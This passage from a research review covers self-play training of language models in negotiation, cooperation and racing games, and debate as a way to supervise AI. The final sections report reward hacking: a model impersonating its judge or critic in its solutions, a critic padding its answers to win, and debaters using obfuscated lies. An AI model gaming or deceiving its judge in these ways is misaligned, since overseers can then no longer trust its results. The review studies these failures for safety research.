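
In the competitive version, the model learned to reach agreements with its own copy but not with GPT-4, and in preliminary tests with people it failed to reach agreement about 95% of the time. It had adopted a private convention of submitting the items that the *other* player should receive. Suppose the players agree that A takes the books and B takes the hats. If both are copies of the model, A writes "hats" and B writes "books", and the two submissions are compatible. But if only A is the model and B follows the rules by submitting its own items, both write "hats" and the deal fails.

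Self-play failed in the zero-sum version, where w is −1, even though this is the only version with a theoretical guarantee. A player who refuses every deal in that version earns zero, which is the value of the game, and so satisfies the guarantee.

### Why copies become greedy

Copies that understand a game perfectly can still settle on an equilibrium that is bad for both. Piche and colleagues studied this in three games, including the coin game described earlier. The simplest is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose simultaneously in each round. The row player's payoff comes first:

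| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors score 1 each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. If the game is repeated, players can reward and punish each other. One way is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move.

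Suppose the game has no fixed end and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while constant defection earns 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14. Against a player who always defects, constant defection earns 10 and constant cooperation earns nothing. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat, which earns each of them 30, and also for both to always defect, which earns each of them 10.

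Ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play led to the worse outcome. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models this way, and every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the coin game, the models told each other the truth about their hands, and then both claimed all ten coins. The rules divide the coins in proportion to the claims, so each player got five. Those five were worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If every coin had gone to the player who valued it more, the average would have been 50.

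Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. It reinforces whatever works against that player's current behaviour and does not account for how one player's choices affect what the other learns.

### How Advantage Alignment works

Advantage Alignment changes the credit that each action receives. Let A be the player's own advantage in a round, meaning how much better things went than expected, and let B be the other player's. The credit for the player's action in round t is

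A_t + βγB_t × Σ γ^(t−k) A_k, where the sum runs over the earlier rounds k.

The constant β sets the strength of the new term, and γ, which is slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. If the player has recently been doing well, the sum is positive and actions that help the other player receive extra credit. If the player has been doing badly, the same actions lose credit.

For example, suppose that Alice gives up some coins, which costs her 1 (A = −1) and helps Bob by 2 (B = +2). With β and γ set to 1 for simplicity:

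| Sum of Alice's earlier advantages | Ordinary credit | Credit with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | −1 + 2 × 3 = +5 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 + 2 × (−3) = −7 |

Training with this credit leads to something like tit-for-tat. Calculating the credit requires Bob's rewards, which are available in self-play, but the finished agent does not need them.

Piche and colleagues compared the resulting agents in the coin game with greedy agents from ordinary training, and with unconditional cooperators trained to maximise the two players' total reward:

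| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy against greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator against greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against its own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agent gave up little to greedy players and took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. Each agent played only copies from its own training run, so the 41.6 result does not show that two independently trained agents would cooperate. The last row is some evidence that they would, because the cooperators were trained separately and the pair still earned 82 of a possible 100 points.

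The best-response test gives stronger evidence. A new model trained against the frozen agent learned to cooperate, while one trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat it, despite having only seven billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its opponent was lying. In a single further run, the same kind of training produced an opponent that exploited GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after about 150 steps.

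### What the method depends on

The agents played half of their training games against a buffer of past versions of themselves. Piche and colleagues removed this buffer and two other components one at a time, and ran each variant three times. The item-splitting game resembles the coin game but has three kinds of item, publicly known values and no messages.

| Training method | Prisoner's dilemma | Item-splitting game | Coin game |
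|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that had the same random deal | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| *Greedy play, for comparison* | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Training against past opponents was essential in the item-splitting game and made little difference in the other two. Without the Advantage Alignment term, it did not prevent greed in any of the three games. A more varied set of opponents does not help if greed works against all of them.

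The method is also unreliable. In both the item-splitting game and the coin game, two of the eight main runs ended in greedy play. In the failed runs, the models gradually lost the ability to follow the required format, similar to the drift that Lewis and colleagues had seen. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another open model, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so better ones might work, but so far the method has succeeded only with Qwen2.5.

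Asking an untrained model to play tit-for-tat takes much less compute than training one. This worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Holding out for a better price, or closing the deal

Bergemann and colleagues used self-play to generate examples to imitate. In their trading game, the buyer has a private maximum price b and the seller a private minimum s. A deal at price p gives the seller (p − s)/(b − s) of the available gain and the buyer the rest. If the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100, a price of $90 gives the seller 75%. In about a third of cases, the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum, so the right result is no deal.

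The researchers first trained Qwen3 models to imitate games that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then applied reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, because two copies learning together might have adapted to each other and ended up playing badly. They also tested the models against o3-mini, which was not used in training. The results below are from cases where a profitable deal was possible.

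| Stage | 8B buyer's share of the gain, against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini | 14B seller's deal rate, against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, which made the larger seller lose many deals. Reinforcement learning then reversed both effects, leaving the models roughly where they had started.

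Bergemann and colleagues attribute the model's unprofitable deals to its reward. The reward was the model's share of the gain if it made a profitable deal, and zero if it walked away or accepted a loss. A seller with a $60 minimum therefore got the same reward for accepting $50 as for refusing it. When no profitable deal was possible, the 8B seller accepted a loss in 4% of its games against o3-mini before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

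This explanation fits the 14B seller, which could earn more overall by closing nearly every deal, but it does not fully explain the 8B buyer's results. Against GPT-4.1, the buyer closed 69.8% of deals after both stages, but its share halved. Its average gain per negotiation, counting failures as zero, therefore fell from about 28% of what was available to about 14%, even though the reward was meant to encourage larger gains. One possible cause is that up to 1.5 of the maximum 2.5 reward points were for valid commands and consistent offers. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning in self-play, so it cannot show whether an opponent that also learned would have led to a better result.

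### Do frontier models need self-play to negotiate well?

General-purpose models can already negotiate about as well as trained people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In 68 games of bargaining over the price of a property, with the students always selling, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the available gain. In a job negotiation with seven issues, GPT-5 used an added planning procedure, and the students had just been coached on that kind of problem. The students took an average of 53.8%, but with only 40 games, the difference could easily be due to chance.

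*PieArena* does not report how any of its 13 models were trained, and the companies behind the leading closed models disclose little. Some of these models may have practised negotiation against copies of themselves or other opponents. DeepSeek-R1 allows a partial check because its developers published an account of its training. According to Bergemann and colleagues, its large-scale reinforcement learning used mathematics and coding problems. Smaller models still learned to bargain harder from its games, although its prompt included negotiating advice from experts. This suggests that strong general reasoning and good instructions are enough for competent bargaining, without self-play at negotiation.

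Direct practice can still help. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 models as sellers against two fixed OpenAI models, then tested the trained sellers against two other buyers on a scale from −0.3 (no deal) to 1 (the seller's best possible contract). Training raised the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 0.525, already about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored as sellers, to 0.601. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained 30-billion-parameter buyer outperformed a general model with a trillion parameters.

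Neither of these experiments used self-play. In SPIRAL's trading game, self-play produced a weaker negotiator than ordinary instruction training did. The evidence that self-play can make a negotiator harder to exploit, as Advantage Alignment did, is stronger than the evidence that it produces better bargains with strangers.

*PieArena* did not include a best-response test of GPT-5, although such a test need not be expensive. Training the opponent that exploited GPT-5 nano took Piche and colleagues about 56 hours on a single H100 processor and $300 in model access fees.

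## Does training against many opponents prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones?

It often does, but the number of opponents matters less than whether they call for different responses. Training with 96 simulated cooking partners produced agents that worked well with unfamiliar partners, whereas training with three large language models produced a worse sales agent than training with just one of them.

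The argument for variety is that no single trick works against every member of a varied pool, so the agent has to learn the game itself. The rival view is that the agent only learns the pool. Suppose an agent practises repeated rock-paper-scissors against two opponents, one that always plays rock and one that always plays scissors. After the first round, either of these rules wins every time:

- If the opponent just played rock, play paper. Otherwise, play rock.
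- Play whatever beats the opponent's last move.

Against a new opponent who always plays paper, the "otherwise, play rock" rule loses every round, while the "beat the last move" rule wins every round. This difference doesn't show up in training scores, so researchers test agents against held-out opponents, which played no part in training.

A held-out test is weaker than the best-response test. If an agent always plays the move that beats its opponent's last one, an opponent who works out this rule can win every round, for example by following rock with scissors, because the agent will play paper. A held-out test is more informative when the new opponents differ greatly from the old ones. A person is usually a harder test than another agent trained by the same method.

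### Fictitious co-play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) studies a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and receive the same reward for each soup they deliver. As in bargaining, agents trained by self-play develop habits that strangers may not share, such as which side to pass on when two cooks meet in a narrow space.

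In their method, fictitious co-play, the researchers first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights, and saved three checkpoints of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to work with all of them. The separate training runs produced partners with different habits, and the early checkpoints stood in for unskilled partners.

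The new agent did better with held-out partners than agents from ordinary self-play or agents from a population of 32 that had all trained together. Agents that share a reward and train together tend to adopt the same habits, so that population was large but not varied.

Strouse and colleagues then changed the pool to find out which kind of variety mattered. The scores are average deliveries per game:

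| Held-out partner | Three checkpoints of each agent | Fully trained agents only | Fully trained only, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Variation in skill mattered most. Varying the network design helped only when the pool lacked the earlier checkpoints.

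In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup, and participants preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a model of human play. One participant said that some partners seemed to know to move around the participant, while others got stuck.

The method can still fail if people want to do something that no partner in the pool did. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the more efficient choice. Every self-play partner therefore makes onion soup, and an agent trained with them spoils the plans of a person who prefers to make tomato soup. Training more partners from different random starting points would not help, because self-play would reward them all for making onion soup.

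Researchers can also deliberately search for partners with different habits. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), is a way to find partners that play well with their own copies but badly with one another. In the paper's Overcooked study, an agent trained with CoMeDi was the only one to score higher with people than an expert human partner did.

### A league of racing drones

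In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small quadrotor drones to race four at a time through a series of gates. They rewarded the drones for making progress and holding a good position in the race, and penalised them for flying too close to others.

The learning drone's opponents were its own past checkpoints 75% of the time. The kth checkpoint had a weight of k^0.9, so with 55 checkpoints, the newest was about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest. The other 25% of the time, opponents came from a set of 20 fixed policies. Four of these had learned alone to fly the fastest possible lap and ignored other drones. The other 16 were checkpoints of four drones that had learned together. Unlike AlphaStar's league, this training population had no exploiters.

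The drones that had learned together had adapted only to their own population. They almost never collided with their training partners because each had settled on a different line through the course. When each raced against copies of itself, average race completion fell to about 60%.

Geles and colleagues compared training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Drones that had trained alone were fastest, averaging 4.93 seconds per lap, but failed to finish most races. Those that had trained only against their own past versions averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of the race. The league-trained drones completed the largest share of the race and averaged 4.96 seconds, so adding other opponents to self-play improved both safety and speed. However, the opponents in these races were only partly unfamiliar, because the league's fixed policies came from two of the five training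 methods being compared.

The league-trained drones, which had not trained against people, also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-against-one races, the drone finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races with Schaepper against three drones, the drones completed 92% of the distance on average and he completed 58%.

These races show that the drones could beat a champion safely, but not how much the league contributed, because drones trained by the other methods did not race him. He was also usually behind, and the paper notes of earlier duels that a drone leading from the start has little risk of hitting its only rival. The drones received everyone's position from a motion-capture system, while he flew by a camera view.

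### Language models against scripted opponents

Three games in a row against the same player give an agent a chance to study that player. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained Qwen3-4B to use this opportunity. After each game, the model wrote notes on what had gone wrong, then read them before the next game. Its reward for each game was the improvement over the previous one, so if the results are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the total is

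R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃.

Only the final result counts, which leaves the model free to experiment in the first two games.

One model trained on noughts and crosses against a varied pool of opponents, half of which used tree search while the rest played fixed patterns or random moves. A second model, trained against a single fixed opponent, did slightly better against a search program that examined 100 lines of play per move. But the model trained on the varied pool reached a 100% success rate sooner against a stronger, held-out program that examined 1,000. Success against the stronger program mostly meant drawing, since beating it is nearly impossible.

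This supports training against varied opponents, but the test is easy. The stronger program is a better version of a familiar opponent, and noughts and crosses is small enough for a model to learn a complete defence. The other held-out opponent, like those used to test MARSHAL, played near-equilibrium poker and did not look for the model's weaknesses.

How training combines opponents also matters. Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts and reinforces the better ones. If one attempt faces a random player and another a strong search program, the comparison partly measures which opponent the model drew. When Yang and colleagues mixed opponents among the attempts being compared, the success rate fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

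Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, divided the opponents by purpose. Their method, SEPO, trains a model to maximise

J = u − λₑe − λ_c c − λₓx.

The first term, u, is the average payoff against a training pool of cooperative opponents. The penalty e measures how much a separate pool of hostile opponents gains beyond a fair payoff. The penalty c measures how readily the model colludes with partners from a third pool, and x measures harm to outsiders. The constants λ weight the penalties.

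Before this training, two models of about four billion parameters learned to imitate expert strategies. The table shows the hostile pool's gains, so lower is better. The two models played different versions of the negotiation game.

| Game and model | Original model | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, Gemma 4 | 0.211 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker, Qwen 3.5 | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0 at step 75, then 0.847 at the end |
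| Negotiation, Gemma 4 | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Negotiation, Qwen 3.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

Imitating mostly cooperative play made both models easier to exploit in negotiation, and further training fixed this. Such gains can be fragile, since Qwen ended training easier to exploit in poker than the original model.

A score of zero means only that the opponents in the hostile pool gained nothing. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that e is not true worst-case exploitability, although the true value can be calculated exactly for Kuhn poker.

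It is also unclear how much the penalties contributed. Suppose two attempts at a game earn 3 and 1. Their average is 2, so they score +1 and −1 relative to the average. Subtracting the same penalty from both lowers the average by the same amount and leaves those scores unchanged, so the penalty has no effect on training. The paper explains this problem and describes a solution, which is to measure the hostile pool's gains separately for each attempt, but its pseudocode subtracts one shared penalty from every attempt. The experiments did not include a version trained on payoff alone, which would have shown how much the penalties contributed.

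### Language models against other language models

A single opponent can be enough when all opponents call for much the same response. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to act for a user without revealing information the other side could exploit, such as a tenant's budget. After each reply, a fixed opponent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tried to infer the user's private facts. A judge model then rated the reply's usefulness U and the leakage L, and the reward was U − 0.5L.

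Training reduced Qwen3-4B's leakage of private facts from 57.7% to 19.0%. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, an opponent not used in training, the model kept 86.5% of this reduction. A trained Llama model kept 82.5%. This would be expected if the models mainly learned to stop volunteering private facts, because any opponent would struggle to discover a budget that the model never states.

Training against either opponent raised the average reward, from 0.24 to 0.50 with Qwen and to 0.37 with Haiku. Both models were tested against Qwen, which favoured the one that had trained against it. On PrincipalBench, a separate test of loyalty to the user, the rate of harmful failures fell from 41.7% to 12.0%, but leaks fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%.

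Salespeople face customers with different objections. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents to telephone possible car buyers and get permission to contact them on WeChat, a messaging service. Their method trains two models together, one as the salesperson and one as the customer. The salesperson's reward depends mainly on success and the customer's on realistic behavior, both scored by a judge model. In 30% of training rounds, one side faces a past checkpoint of the other.

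In the test, GPT-5.5 played 500 held-out customers, each of whom received three calls. The table compares sales agents with nine billion parameters. The success rate per call can be calculated from the shares of customers who agreed at least once, at least twice and all three times.

| Customer during reinforcement learning | Agreed at least once in three calls | Success per call |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of real calls only) | 62.8% | 29.9% |
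| Fixed Qwen model trained on real calls | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.5-122B | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| Customer model that also learned | 89.6% | 58.9% |

Training against the pool of three customers was barely better than no reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with the other two customers interfered with what the agent learned from DeepSeek. The grouping problem found in *MAGE* is an unlikely cause, because the agent met only one of the three customers for each prompt. The result appears to come from a single training run, so it could also be due to chance. Even so, it is a counterexample to the idea that adding capable opponents always helps.

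Joint training also did well in the game of dividing books, hats and balls. The two jointly trained agents reached agreement with GLM-5.2, a model they had not trained against, in 94.8% and 92.9% of games, compared with 88.4% for an agent trained against DeepSeek. Their average gains, counting failures as zero, were also higher, so they did not reach more agreements by conceding more.

The paper argues that training against a fixed opponent produces agents that exploit that opponent's habits. This fits the agent trained against a Qwen model, whose agreement rate fell from 89.7% with that model to 59.6% with DeepSeek. But the agent trained against DeepSeek reached agreement slightly more often with the unfamiliar GLM-5.2 than with DeepSeek. It reached agreement with a copy of itself in only 46.2% of games. The paper treats this as evidence of overfitting, but the cause may be that both copies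 bargain hard.

Joint training can also produce habits that work less well outside the training partnership. The two jointly trained agents agreed with each other in 97.4% of games, but each agreed with its own copy in only about 71%. Training collapsed when the researchers removed both past checkpoints and another stabilising measure, but they never removed the checkpoints alone, so the experiment cannot isolate the checkpoints' value.

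### When rotating partners made no clear difference

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) found no significant benefit from training with varied partners. In their cooperative game, two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. They compared a simpler method, IPPO, in which four agents with separate networks learned together, with one in which the partners rotated among policies trained with three different learning algorithms.

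The researchers then replaced one teammate with a policy from a fourth algorithm. The agents trained with rotating partners averaged 174.5 points and the others 129.4, but the standard deviations were 180 and 154. With scores this variable, reliably detecting a real difference of 45 points would take roughly 200 games per method, and the researchers do not state how many they ran. The result is consistent with either no benefit or a fairly large one.

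The stronger evidence against the need for variety is that the IPPO agents showed no sign of overfitting to their usual teammates. They averaged 125.1 points with those teammates and 129.4 with the newcomer. Rotating partners therefore had no overfitting to correct, and it tripled the total amount of training.

The racing drones that learned together used the same basic algorithm, but they did depend on their partners. One likely reason is that racing drones must divide up a narrow course, which they can do in many arbitrary ways, while a drone chasing a visible target can act sensibly regardless of who spotted it. The test may also have been too easy, because the newcomer used a close variant of an algorithm already in the rotation.

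### What makes a pool diverse?

"Diverse" has meant something different in almost every experiment:

| Study | What varied among the training opponents | Opponents or partners in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Starting weights and skill | New agents and 114 people |
| Geles and colleagues | Checkpoint age and training method | A mixed field of drones and one champion pilot |
| Yang and colleagues | Scripted strategies | A stronger search program and a near-equilibrium player |
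| Arumugam and colleagues | Scripted strategies, grouped by purpose | Mainly the same pools |
| Huang and colleagues | Random variation in one model's output | A model from another company |
| Wang and colleagues | Stages in a partner's learning | Other language models |
| LeRoy and Kolb | Learning algorithm | One related algorithm |

For training purposes, it is useful to call opponents diverse if different policies do best against them. Ten buyers with different personalities count as one opponent if they all give in after the third refusal. Two buyers can share a personality and still be different opponents, for example if one rewards patience and the other responds to it by walking away.

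Models may be similar even when they come from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models' answers to the same open-ended prompts were 71 to 82% similar on average, as measured by a program that compares meaning. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives overlapping web text and similar training methods as likely reasons.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that those percentages overstate the problem. Answers to the same prompt typically scored 70 to 72% even when they expressed different ideas, because they addressed the same subject. But some excess similarity remained. When 15 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river.

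Models that write similarly can still use different strategies. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) tested ten models and found that their strengths varied enough between games that a player could gain by choosing which model to use. But *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the language of the prompt affected strategy in repeated games more than the choice of model did. Arabic prompts, for example, consistently produced the most unconditional defection. Changing the instructions given to one model may therefore vary the opponents more than adding another company's model would.

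A developer could check a pool's strategic variety by training an agent against all but one of its members, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each member. If the agent always does as well against the left-out opponent as against the others, the pool contains little strategic variety, or the task doesn't require it.

Even a pool that passes this check may not represent people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared frontier models with people in simulated races to develop AI and found a wider range of strategies among the people. None of the four experiments with language agents tested them against people. This matters because Facebook's early negotiating agents improved only against simulated people.

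## What does debate training achieve when a fallible judge decides who wins?

Debate training can delay reward hacking and make a judge somewhat more accurate, but debaters also learn to exploit the judge. In most of the games covered so far, a program determined the winner. In debate, two copies of a model argue before a weaker judge, and whichever convinces the judge wins.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this game as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. It works as follows:

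1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Self-play trains each debater to maximise its chance of winning, which makes the game zero-sum.

After training, the model can answer questions without a debate, because it has learned to give answers that would survive one.

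Suppose Alice claims there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. Checking this directly means testing every number. In a debate, Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong figure. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

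Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the human judge with H, any procedure that gives a quick yes or no. For a question q, the possible forms of supervision are:

| Who contributes | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | H(q) says yes |
| Alice, who offers evidence x | There is an x for which H(q, x) says yes |
| Alice, then Bob, who replies with y | There is an x for which H(q, x, y) says yes whatever y Bob chooses |

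Each extra turn lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Evidence from one agent is enough only for problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge follows its procedure without error.

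### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

A simplified version of the game shows why the claim matters. Suppose that when one debater tells the truth and the other lies, the judge picks the truthful one with probability p. If both do the same, each wins half the time. The table gives the first debater's chance of winning:

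| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell the truth** | 50% | p |
| **Lie** | 1 − p | 50% |

If p is 70%, telling the truth is the best response to either kind of opponent, so two truthful debaters are at equilibrium. If p is 40%, lying is the best response to both, and self-play would train both debaters to lie. p depends on the judge and the question, so a better training algorithm cannot raise it.

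In an encouraging early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that could not see the rest. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels, but when the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to commit to a false answer in advance.

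A liar has more options in ordinary language. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which the liar's opponent cannot efficiently find the false step. If one of 100 plausible steps is false and the opponent can only guess which, it will find the false step 1% of the time. Theorists designed a variant called prover–estimator debate to reduce this risk. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

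The judge's rules also affect p. In the original proposal, the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie, however convincing its other points are. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) relaxed this rule in its experiments with human debaters. It acknowledges that, in the worst case, judges can then decide only when one side has proved its case, and cannot treat a failure to refute an argument as evidence that the argument is right.

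### An early success in training debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. An earlier attempt by another researcher found no significant improvement.

The debates were about multiple-choice questions on short stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the parts of it they quoted, which a program marked as genuine. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. In the original proposal, by contrast, both debaters may choose the same answer and neither has to lie.

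The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4, then learned from debates against themselves. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from each. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's answer. Training then moved the model towards preferring speech y₀ to speech y₁ with probability

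P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1/(1 + e^(−7(r(y₀) − r(y₁)))).

If the judge's final confidence is 80% after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. Standard direct preference optimisation would use only which speech did better, not by how much.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, tuned on human judgments of earlier debates. Without this tuning, its verdict matched the answer in a one-sided argument 72% of the time, though half of those arguments were for the wrong answer.

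Training raised the debater's win rate against other checkpoints from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only to imitate debates. "Consultants", models that argue for an assigned answer without an opponent, received the same kind of training. The judge then accepted the consultant's answer more often, but its accuracy did not improve.

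Arnesen and colleagues also tested which part of a debate helped the judge. These figures are averages over all the checkpoints:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could reply to the other | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a one-sided case came from the judge hearing both sides. Verdicts were as accurate after one round of speeches, which leaves no room for replies, as after two. The experiment therefore supports debate training but doesn't confirm the original explanation that it works because debaters expose each other's lies.

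The trained debaters became more informative. They quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Because the judge couldn't see the story, extra quotations were bound to help. That benefit might disappear if the judge already had all the evidence and only lacked the skill to assess it.

### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

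Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the reward comes from a model's judgment. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not learn during training. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

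In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, arguing against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

To detect reward hacking, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

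MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. For example, suppose that a model solves 70 of 100 problems both before and after it learns to fool the judge:

| | Before | After |
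|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The reward rises sharply even though the model is no better at mathematics. Similarly, in the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell and the model's accuracy peaked and then declined. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and it did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

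With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the model largely kept its peak accuracy.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 (45%) of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Without correct answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so does not know when to stop training.

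Slower learning may explain part of this stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. However, two other attempts to protect the judge, both without a critic, failed. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, the model learned to exploit it faster than in the baseline. When the model had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

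Evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs to learn too. In preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn, debate did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment that selected the best of many sampled arguments instead of training a model. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic's arguments added little.

### The critic can exploit the judge too

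Debate also gives the critic an incentive to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's responses grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50–150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restricts them, and they note that short critiques may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

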